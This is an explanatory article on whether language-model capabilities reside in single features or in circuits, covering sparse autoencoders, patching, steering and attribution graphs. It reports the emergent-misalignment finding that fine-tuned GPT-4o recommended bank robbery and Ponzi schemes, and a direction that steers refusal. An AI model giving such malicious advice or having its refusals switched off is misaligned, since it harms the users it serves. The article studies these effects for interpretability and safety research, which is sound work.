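# Do a language model's capabilities reside in individual features or in circuits of interacting features?

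## Features, circuits and what it means for a capability to reside in one of them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights, and nobody specifies what each weight is for. In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, researchers record the numbers inside a running model and alter some of them to try to work out how the model gets from a prompt to an answer.

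Researchers describe what they find inside a language model at two levels. A feature is a direction or pattern in the model's internal activity that responds to one recognisable thing, such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". A circuit is a set of model parts together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. It is not obvious which level a capability belongs to. If a model can add two numbers, that ability might reside in a few identifiable features. Or it might exist only in the interactions among many features, so that no particular few could be identified as the ability to add.

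### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. Within a layer, attention heads move information between token positions, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) use a bank of neurons to process each position separately.

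Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example small enough to hold in one's head. The prompt is "Nobel Peace" and the right continuation is "Prize". In the first layer an attention head copies the vector for "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", so the stream at that position now holds a mixture of the two words. In the next layer one MLP neuron responds to the mixture and adds a vector that raises the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the model matters. (A real circuit, they add, is much messier.)

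Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell), \qquad h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

leaving out a normalisation step. The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vector plus everything the components have added so far. This matters for circuits, because a component in layer 2 can affect one in layer 20 directly, without passing through the layers between.

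### Why single neurons are hard to read

Unlike the neuron in the "Nobel" example, which has one function, real neurons often have several. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property, they generated images that strongly excite the neuron. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element. Such "polysemantic" neurons make a computation very hard to follow. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections at once.

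Olah and colleagues explain this by superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. In the same classifier, they found a neuron that specifically detects cars, with wheels in the lower part of its input and car windows in the upper part. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They think the model saves neurons this way. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

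A toy calculation shows how two neurons can represent three features, and when this fails. Suppose the neurons' activity can be negative or positive, and the features "Texas", "French text" and "ends in 5" have directions 120 degrees apart in the plane, at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The first neuron changes with all three features, so its activity alone is little help in identifying which are active. If only "Texas" is active, at strength 1, the activity is (1, 0), and its projections onto the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Discarding the negative values leaves only "Texas", at the right strength. If "Texas" and "French text" are both active at strength 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step leaves the right two features, but at half their true strength. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the information is lost. Packing features this way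 therefore works as long as they seldom occur together, as Olah and colleagues suggest is true of cars and dogs.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to several unrelated things even when there are enough neurons to represent each one separately.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If features are directions, one needs a way of finding the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers train on activations recorded from the language model. For an activation vector $h$ it computes

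$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b_{\text{out}}.$$

The encoder, $W_{\text{in}}$, has one row per feature and measures how far $h$ points along each row. The activation function $\sigma$ sets most of the results to zero; the simplest choice, ReLU, zeroes everything negative. This gives $z$, a long list of feature strengths with only a few entries above zero. The decoder, $W_{\text{out}}$, has one column per feature, and these columns are the dictionary. It rebuilds $h$ by adding up the columns of the active features. The two-neuron calculation above is a tiny autoencoder with three features and no bias terms.

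Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The reconstruction term penalises any difference between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The sparsity term penalises the total strength of the active features, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains that the middle layer may be tens of thousands or even millions of units wide, so without a penalty the network could simply copy its input through. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but a count provides no useful gradient for training, so the autoencoder uses the sum of their strengths instead. This penalty tends to make the autoencoder understate the strength of features that are clearly present. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

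Researchers then look at the passages of text on which a feature is most active and name it. Both the names and the dictionary are somewhat provisional, because retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can yield a noticeably different set of features.

A sparse autoencoder describes a state: which features make up this vector at this point. A transcoder imitates a computation. Its encoder reads what goes into an MLP block and its decoder tries to produce what comes out:

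$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{out}} - (W_{\text{out}}z+b_{\text{out}})\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1, \qquad z=\sigma(W_{\text{in}}h^{\text{in}}+b_{\text{in}}).$$

In the "Nobel" example, an ideal autoencoder placed just after the attention head would show "Nobel" and "Peace" as active features. An ideal transcoder for the next MLP block would have a feature that activates for the pair and writes "Prize". In practice the distinction is less sharp. Grindrod notes that both tools start by encoding their input as features and that these features overlap considerably, though the transcoder's tend to represent what its particular MLP block processes.

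A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature write to all later layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used one with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used it to build attribution graphs, which show how active features influence one another on a single prompt.

### Two views with a common origin

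The words "feature" and "circuit", in the sense used here, go back to *Zoom In*, which made both part of one research programme. Olah and colleagues speculated that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks" and correspond to directions. They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand too. In their model case, a curve-detecting neuron takes strong positive input from earlier, cruder curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and negative input from those of opposite orientation.

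"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gives seven arguments that certain neurons in a vision model detect curves. Three of them are about circuits. Two examine how the neuron gets its input and what later neurons use it for, and the third shows that weights set by hand to the same design behave much like the originals. The evidence for this individual feature therefore came partly from its connections.

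The nodes of a circuit in a language model may be features, neurons, attention heads or whole MLP blocks. A circuit may describe how the model processes one prompt or how it performs a task. For all these kinds of circuit, there are two opposed views about where a capability resides, and it helps to state them more starkly than most researchers would.

On the single-feature view, each capability corresponds to a few identifiable features, and the rest of the network is general-purpose support that would serve any other capability equally well. Someone who finds those features can tell when the model is using the capability, and can remove or strengthen it. Something close to this seems true of refusal. Barez and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) in which a single direction in the residual stream steers a model towards or away from refusing requests.

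On the circuit view, a capability is a way that features interact, so looking for the features that hold it mistakes what kind of thing it is. For example, a feature for "ends in 5" can be used in addition, dates and prices, and a computation counts as addition because of how such features feed into one another. Barez and colleagues mention the most radical form of this view, a proposal that features may not exist as separate objects in the model and may instead emerge from the workings of circuits.

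An intermediate position is that features are parts and capabilities are arrangements of those parts. Lindsey and colleagues are close to this position. They compare features to cells, the building blocks of an organism, and say that finding the building blocks is not enough, since one must also know how they interact. They also warn that features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined. The position could be shown to be wrong, because it implies that the same feature should recur in different capabilities, and that cutting the connections between features should destroy an ability even if every feature still responds to its own concept.

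### Representing, triggering and computing

The disagreement arises partly from confusing three things a feature might do. It may represent a concept, meaning its activation rises and falls with the concept's presence. It may trigger a behaviour, meaning that raising its activation starts the behaviour. Or it may carry out part of the computation that produces the behaviour, helping turn inputs into the right output.

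The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Templeton and colleagues found in a Claude model in 2024. Grindrod recounts that they increased its activation until the model talked only about the bridge and identified itself as the bridge. The feature represents the bridge and makes the model talk about it, but the grammar of those sentences and any correct facts about the bridge's history or engineering came from elsewhere in the network.

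An outside classifier can detect information in a model's activity even if no later layer uses that information. For this reason, Barez and colleagues define a feature as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept appears in behaviour. They also caution against reading too much into the refusal result, because a direction that steers refusal may be one of several structures that represent it, and the others may be undiscovered.

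### Intervening on a model

To get from correlation to cause, researchers change something inside the model and watch the output. They have three main ways of doing so.

Researchers steer a model by raising or lowering the strength of a feature or direction while the model runs. To get a visible effect, they often have to push it well beyond any level it would normally reach. Grindrod notes that this makes steering rather artificial and often breaks the model.

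In ablation, researchers set a part's activity to zero, or to its average over many texts, to see what fails without it. The average is slightly better justified, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. But ablation is imprecise. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activity also encodes that the sentence is in English and that it states a fact about a location. Removing a part that matters for any of these may spoil the answer.

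Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and saves its internal activity. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one piece of its activity with the saved version, and measure how far the answer moves from "Rome" to "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the experiment finds parts of the model that deal with the landmark. If the first prompt were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, it would find parts that deal with language.

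The direction of a patch determines what it shows. Copying activity from a "corrupted" run, where the behaviour is absent, into a clean run shows which parts the behaviour depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising copies clean activity into the corrupted run and shows which parts are enough to restore the behaviour. In the "Nobel" example, noising identifies the attention head, the neuron and the vectors for both words, while denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved value from the clean run already includes the result of the upstream computation.

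### Four tests

Such experiments feed into four tests. Let $S$ be a set of parts, and let $M$ be the model's average score on some behaviour. Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1-\frac{M(\text{activity of } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{everything outside } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{intact})}.$$

A part is necessary to the extent that the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient to the extent that it produces the behaviour alone. Damaging any large part of a network will hurt performance somewhat, so a fair test of necessity needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares the loss from ablating a circuit with the loss from ablating a random set of components of the same size and mix of types.

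They also argue that necessity and sufficiency give little information about how a model performs a particular task, and they add two tests. One is for consistency, or whether the same parts recur across examples of the task. To measure it, they extract a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, collect the parts that appear in at least a given share of those circuits (half, for instance), and calculate how much of the average single-prompt circuit these shared parts cover.

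Specificity is whether the parts matter more for this task than for others. Li and Subramani measure it by taking the accuracy lost on a task when they ablate its own circuit and subtracting the average loss on that task when they ablate the circuits of other tasks. If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 40 points, and ablating circuits for unrelated tasks lowers it by 39 on average, the difference is one point. The addition circuit would then be vital to addition, but apparently only because it is vital to tasks in general.

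### The light switch

A light switch passes all four tests even though it produces no light. The lamp stays dark if the switch is removed, so the switch is necessary. Flicking it on lights the lamp, so it looks sufficient. It is consistent because it works every evening, and specific because it has no effect on the kettle. The bulb produces the light, using current that arrives through the wiring from a distant generator.

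The sufficiency test is the weak point, because the name covers two different experiments. One turns a part on and leaves the rest of the system working normally. The other keeps the part and replaces everything outside it, as the formula above requires. A light switch passes the first test but fails the second, because it can't produce light without a bulb, wiring and power. Steering a feature and denoising the "Prize" neuron are both experiments of the first kind. They can show that a feature starts or restores a behaviour in a model whose other parts are working normally, but not that the feature itself carries out the computation behind that behaviour.

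Testing whether a component is necessary for a capability can mislead in two ways. The component may be necessary for many other capabilities too, as a generator is for everything it powers. A component that contributes to the capability may also seem unnecessary because another can replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one does not repair it. If either A or B is enough, corrupting only one has no effect, and when both are corrupted, restoring either one repairs the output. Language models contain arrangements of the second kind. When researchers ablate certain attention heads, "backup" heads make up for the loss, by about 70 per cent in one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. An ablation there would reveal only about 30 per cent of the original head's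 contribution.

Passing the strict version of sufficiency is much better evidence, but the easiest way to pass is to include more parts, and a large enough set will contain some that contribute nothing. Locating a capability requires something closer to a wiring diagram, with evidence that the diagram is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls for four results together: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit. The replacement circuit is the most demanding of these. Olah and colleagues built one when they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that knowing only which part turns the behaviour on or off.

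### Being able to and tending to

How much the light-switch problem matters depends on whether one is trying to locate a capability, such as being able to add, or a disposition, such as tending to be rude. Rudeness shifts a model's answers in roughly the same way whatever the question, so one fixed vector added to the residual stream could plausibly produce that shift. Addition is different because the right answer depends on both numbers, and a fixed push towards "95" makes the model answer 95 to every sum. Raising one feature might still improve a model's arithmetic if the machinery for adding was already there but idle, in which case the feature would be the switch that turns that machinery on.

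Dispositions and capabilities also call for different measurements. Measuring a disposition means counting how often a kind of output occurs, while measuring a capability requires checking correctness over many varied inputs. In practice, researchers who look for the circuit behind a capability define that capability by a dataset of questions that exercise it, so their findings are about those questions. For example, a circuit found for two-digit sums may or may not be the one the model uses for a sum in a word problem.

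Some behaviours combine a tendency with an ability. To refuse harmful requests, a model must tend to decline them and be able to tell which requests are harmful. The refusal direction is good evidence about the tendency, but adding it to the residual stream does not help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

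## Experiments that change one feature at a time

The best-known evidence for the single-feature view is still the 2024 demonstration with the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, where changing one sparse autoencoder feature changed the model's behaviour throughout. Sparse autoencoders had only just been applied to models with billions of parameters, a development Barez and colleagues date to the middle of that year. Talking about a bridge is hardly a capability, but researchers have since steered features connected with more consequential behaviour, and in a few cases with whether the model gets the right answer.

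### Persona features

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it at OpenAI with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

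To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 test questions, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. Then they steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. For each feature, they looked for the strongest steering that left no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent.

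One of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, stood out. Increasing its activation made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and decreasing it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined.

Ten features out of 2.1 million is close to what the single-feature view predicts, but ten is only where the filtering stopped, and the other 990 candidates may have had some influence too. The behaviour is also a disposition rather than a capability. GPT-4o could presumably already explain a Ponzi scheme, and the training changed how often it recommended one. Other results in the paper fit that reading. Reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, also produced misalignment. Wang and colleagues point out that a score carries far less information than a written example,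 and suggest that the training taps a representation the model already has. Training on only 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes the same two-way test on three smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The test uses whatever strength produces the most misalignment with at most 10 per cent incoherent answers. This is a sensible way to find an intervention that changes behaviour, but the resulting misalignment rate is a maximum, not the feature's usual effect.

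### One feature that starts a chain of thought

Reasoning is a harder test for the single-feature view because the model must find the right answer to each of many different questions. Many models do much better on such questions when the prompt asks them to work step by step before answering, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. Two papers from January 2026 disagree about what role, if any, individual features play in reasoning.

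He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, tried to get the effect of a step-by-step instruction without giving one. They took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and gave each to a model twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to reason step by step. They recorded which features were active just before the model produced its first token, and selected as candidates those whose average activation differed most between the two prompts. Then they steered with each candidate alone and kept those with a consistently good effect.

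The intervention raised only one feature in each Llama model, five in each Qwen model and ten in each Gemma model, and only while the model produced the first token of its answer. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test questions that each model answered correctly.

| Model | Features steered | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 |
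| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 |

These are large gains for a change at one token, and they depend on the choice of feature. When He and colleagues raised random features from the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy averaged 26.1 per cent over ten runs. They also tried a cruder direction, the difference between the model's average activity under the two prompts. This reached 68.4 per cent on Llama-3.1-8B, nearly as high as the feature, but had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B.

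Steering helped less on a logic task from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, where it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 50.8 to 61.6 per cent, compared with 77.2 for a chain-of-thought prompt. It hardly helped on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. He and colleagues think this is because GPQA depends little on multi-step reasoning, but it seems at least as likely that a length limit cut answers short. The two Qwen models' step-by-step answers to GPQA averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little spread, which suggests that a limit of about 512 cut most of them off. Five of the six models scored below 25 per cent with a chain-of-thought prompt, which is worse than guessing among four options. When the researchers tested a DeepSeek-R1 model whose answers ran to more than 3,500 tokens, steering raised its GPQA score from 34.3 to 41.4 per cent and a chain-of-thought prompt raised it to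 42.9. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, it may have lowered the Qwen models' chain-of-thought scores there, making steering look better by comparison.

Several further measurements suggest what the feature does. Without steering, the most likely first tokens from Llama-3.1-8B were answers or the beginnings of answers, such as "$" and "16". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let". Steering a few tokens later had little effect. Steering also added little when the prompt already asked for a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B gained about five points on GSM8K, but the scores of three of the other models changed by less than half a point.

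The feature's activation also did not predict whether an answer was right. He and colleagues conclude that it indicates a mode of answering, not the quality of the reasoning, as one would expect of a trigger. It may not be the usual trigger, though. Over 200 GSM8K samples, the correlation between its activation and the presence of a chain-of-thought prompt was only 0.14. Under that prompt, its peak activation early in the answer averaged 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.41, so it was probably inactive on most questions. In those cases, the written instruction must have started the reasoning in some other way.

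One result suggests that the candidate features do more than trigger chain-of-thought reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, with a chain-of-thought prompt in place, subtracting the contributions of 25 of these features throughout the prompt and the answer lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 61.1 to 12.1 per cent, yet the answers stayed long. If the features were only a trigger, the model should have gone back to short, direct answers. But this intervention is much heavier than steering at one token, and the random-feature control covered only steering. Removing 25 other active features from every position might do similar damage.

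### Features that respond to the look of reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ambiguity in this way of finding features. Step-by-step text contains reasoning, but it also has characteristic words, such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". A feature that responds to those words can separate step-by-step text from other text just as well as a feature that responds to reasoning.

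They also give a mathematical reason to expect sparse autoencoders to favour the vocabulary. Suppose the model's activity on a passage of reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The vector $g$ is random and spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, which stand for the many ways of expressing the same reasoning. Suppose too that the dictionary contains all of these directions exactly. The sparsity penalty $\lambda$ then shrinks every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets to zero any that are smaller than that. The cue has only one coordinate, so it loses $\lambda/2$ once. The reasoning has many small coordinates, and most of them disappear. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives outside the cue direction is at most

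$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

For example, let $a=b=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, with 100 directions for the reasoning. The cue and the reasoning then start with equal length. The cue keeps three quarters of its strength. The reasoning coordinates have a typical size of 0.1, so only about one in 80 exceeds the threshold of 0.25, and about 0.2 per cent of the reasoning's squared length survives. Real activity may not look like this, and the paper offers the calculation as motivation for its experiments.

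Those experiments cover 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, Ma and colleagues compared passages of worked reasoning with ordinary web text and selected the 100 features that best distinguished them. They first inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate a feature into the web text. In the main runs, on two Gemma-3 models and a DeepSeek-R1 model, this was enough to significantly raise the activation of 45 to 90 of the 100 features.

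The researchers gave a sample of the remaining features to Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. It then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning so that the pattern was absent. None of the 248 features in the main runs met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks".

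The standard is strict. A feature fails if it responds to some text that contains no reasoning or doesn't respond to some reworded reasoning, and a determined search might find such exceptions for almost any feature. It would help to know how many features for simpler concepts would pass the same test.

The paper ends with a small steering test on Gemma-3-12B, using the three features at layer 22 that best separated the two kinds of text. Without steering, the model solved 26.7 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Steering with one feature left this score unchanged, while the second cut it to 20.0 per cent and the third to 10.0 per cent. On GPQA, the same features, in the same order, lowered the score from 37.9 per cent to 33.3, 13.6 and 20.2 per cent. The AIME figures are rough because the competition has only 30 problems, so the worst result is a drop from eight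 correct answers to three.

### Whether the two papers conflict

The two studies hardly disagree about accuracy. The baseline in the test by Ma and colleagues already had a chain-of-thought prompt with a worked example, whereas He and colleagues found their big gains in models told to answer directly. The fair comparison is with the models that He and colleagues steered on top of a chain-of-thought prompt. Because the prompt already elicited step-by-step reasoning, steering brought no real gain for Gemma-3-12B there either. Its score went from 92.7 to 92.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 24.4 to 22.2 per cent on GPQA.

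The experiments also used different features. At layer 31 of Gemma-3-12B, He and colleagues kept features that had helped when steered, while Ma and colleagues worked at layer 22 and kept features that separated two kinds of text. Ma and colleagues also steered much more strongly in one respect, adding twice the feature's highest natural activation, apparently at every token. This could disrupt a long calculation whatever the feature represented, and they did not test a random feature for comparison.

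Researchers disagree about what the features mean. He and colleagues claim that their feature is linked to the computation and not to the surface form of the text. They tested a prompt that asked for a restatement of the problem with "First", "Next" and "Therefore" but no calculation. It activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did, while instructions such as "Think carefully before answering" activated it strongly. This rules out those connecting words as the cue, but not other cues. The procedure of Ma and colleagues searches for any cue that activates a feature, but neither paper reports its results for the features that raised GSM8K scores.

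The steering result would hold even if the feature were only a cue. Suppose all it does is make "Let" more likely as the first word. After writing "Let", a model will usually set up the problem and then solve it, because text beginning with "Let" tends to continue that way. Ma and colleagues make the same point about "wait". He and colleagues cite earlier work that brought out step-by-step reasoning without a special prompt, just by changing how the model's next token was chosen. One could test this explanation by forcing the word "Let" and leaving the features alone. If Llama-3.1-8B then scored about 73 per cent, forcing that one word would have worked as well as steering the feature.

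### Base models and the timing of steps

If a feature can start existing machinery, how much of the machinery for reasoning does a model have before anyone trains it to reason? Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. Each pair consists of a base model, trained mainly to predict text, and a "thinking" model that developers made by training the base model further on long chains of reasoning.

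For each thinking model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with only 5 to 15 features on the model's average activity over each sentence of its reasoning. The features are meant to capture kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. The researchers argued that the autoencoder's directions explain variation in the activity but may have little causal effect, so they trained a separate steering direction in the base model for each kind of step.

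The two models then run side by side, and the experiment changes the base model's activity only when they disagree on the next token. In those cases, the most active feature in the thinking model determines which direction to add to the base model's activity, and the base model produces the token.

For thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, steering the base models closed about 76 per cent of the gap in accuracy between the base and thinking models. On GSM8K, steering only 11.5 per cent of the tokens raised Qwen2.5-32B from 69.5 to 95.5 per cent, compared with 97.2 per cent for its thinking counterpart. Steering closed less of the gap on MATH500, a set of harder problems, where it raised accuracy from 61.1 to 81.8 per cent, compared with 95.8 per cent for the thinking model.

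Recovery was much lower for distilled models, which learn by imitating another model's written reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues reported 11 per cent. The four distilled models in their table average under 9 per cent, and including QwQ-32B, which learned both by imitation and by reinforcement, brings the average to 11. The base model Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse on GSM8K with steering than without it.

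For the models trained by reinforcement learning, then, steering seems to activate abilities that the base model already had, but applying one direction once would not have been enough. Venhoff and colleagues checked this on a small pair and a large pair of models, in which the full method recovered about 77 per cent of the difference. When they chose the kind of step at random, recovery dropped to between 20 and 28 per cent. When they replaced the trained directions with random ones, the base models did worse than with no steering. The thinking model supplies a schedule of which kind of step to take at each point, and the researchers expect such a schedule to be hard to break down into individual features.

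The thinking model may be supplying more than timing. The two models disagree where the base model is about to depart from the better model's reasoning, so marking those points already gives the base model a hint. The researchers also trained the directions to reproduce the thinking model's next tokens. They argue, reasonably, that a handful of fixed directions can't store the answers to hundreds of problems. Still, the experiment requires a second, fully trained model, so it is weak evidence that reasoning resides in a few features.

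This may explain why a single intervention was enough for He and colleagues. Their models had already learned to produce a chain of thought on request. Once started, that routine presumably determines when each step happens, whereas a base model needs repeated interventions.

The distilled models also show that negative results can be hard to interpret. Their base models may have lacked the necessary steps, or the training may have failed to find directions that induce them. Venhoff and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

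### Removing features for single words

Most of the evidence so far comes from adding activity to features rather than ablating them. For "reasoning", it is hard even to agree on what an ablation should break. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose a much simpler case. They studied features that respond to one word and its variants, so they could measure the effect of an ablation on the model's score for that word.

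Wherever a single-word feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and measured the change in the word's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They did the same with random features of similar activation strength. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, across seven combinations of model and dictionary, removing single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing random ones did.

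Cho and colleagues selected the features by how closely their directions match the model's own vectors for words, so subtracting a feature might lower the matching word's score almost by definition. They therefore repeated the comparison against features with a similar match, and the effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

Effects of this size hardly justify calling the features necessary, because in most cases the model can still produce the word without its feature. Removing a feature that responds to an ordinary noun lowered the word's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces the odds of the word by about 6 per cent if the other logits stay the same. For features that respond to numbers and digits, the average fall was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 40 per cent.

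Depth made a large difference. In Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries from the GemmaScope collection, the average fall was 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.262 in the last. Disruption to the layers in between was instead about seven times greater for early features than for late ones. Late features act on the output almost directly, while early ones matter mainly through what later layers do with them, so even a feature for a single word can have most of its effect through its connections.

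How much a model appears to rely on a feature also depends partly on the dictionary that defined it. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, the word returned to within twice its original rank in the same layer after 96 to 98 per cent of removals, as if other features were compensating for the missing one. With GemmaScope on Gemma-2 models, it did so after 62 to 71 per cent. Those dictionaries belong to different language models, so either the dictionaries or the models could explain the difference. But Cho and colleagues also found differences between two families of dictionary on the same Gemma models, for features matched word by word. This dependence on the dictionary is a problem well beyond features for single words.

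### What a successful steering experiment licenses

When steering works, the safest conclusion is that the model as a whole already had the capability. He and colleagues left the weights of Llama-3.1-8B unchanged and steered the same feature by the same amount for every question. A fixed change can't supply answers that differ from question to question, so whatever took the model from 24.5 to 73.3 per cent was already in the model, and the direct prompt was failing to bring it out. An ordinary test would therefore have underestimated what the model could do.

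One can also conclude that activating the feature can trigger the capability, provided that activating random features does not have the same effect. For this to be how the model usually triggers the capability, the feature must also be active without steering, and in Llama-3.1-8B it probably was not most of the time.

Neither conclusion establishes where the reasoning happens. The push would have had the same effect whether three features or three thousand did the arithmetic, so even a very large gain does not show that the feature that triggers the reasoning also carries it out. This distinction matters less for a disposition such as the toxic persona, because the feature that produces the shift may be a large part of the mechanism.

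To get evidence about the computation, researchers have to vary the content of an intervention and predict how the output will change. They have replaced "Texas" with "California" at the intermediate step of a two-step question, and changed the word a model was planning to use at the end of a line of verse. Each time they altered only a few features, much as in the steering experiments, but to predict the new output they had to know which later features would take the new value as input and what those features would compute from it.

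## Tracing a two-step answer through a network of features

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model might do the same, or training on many similar sentences might have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin". Both routes give the same answer, so Lindsey and colleagues looked for the intermediate step inside the model. This is the prompt on which they replaced "Texas" with "California".

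Before replacing anything, they needed a map of which features affect which others, called an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

### Building a model out of features

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features will be the nodes of the map. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of that layer's MLP block, the transcoder computes

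$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, which gives the feature strengths $a^\ell$. The second equation approximates the MLP output of layer $\ell$ using features from that layer and every earlier one, so each feature has a separate decoder for every layer it writes to.

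Training minimises the reconstruction error, added up over all layers, plus the sparsity penalty

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\,a^{\ell}_i\big).$$

Here $W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}$ concatenates all the decoders of one feature, and $c$ is a constant. Tanh levels off at 1, so making an already strong feature stronger adds almost nothing to the penalty, whereas the penalty in a basic sparse autoencoder keeps growing.

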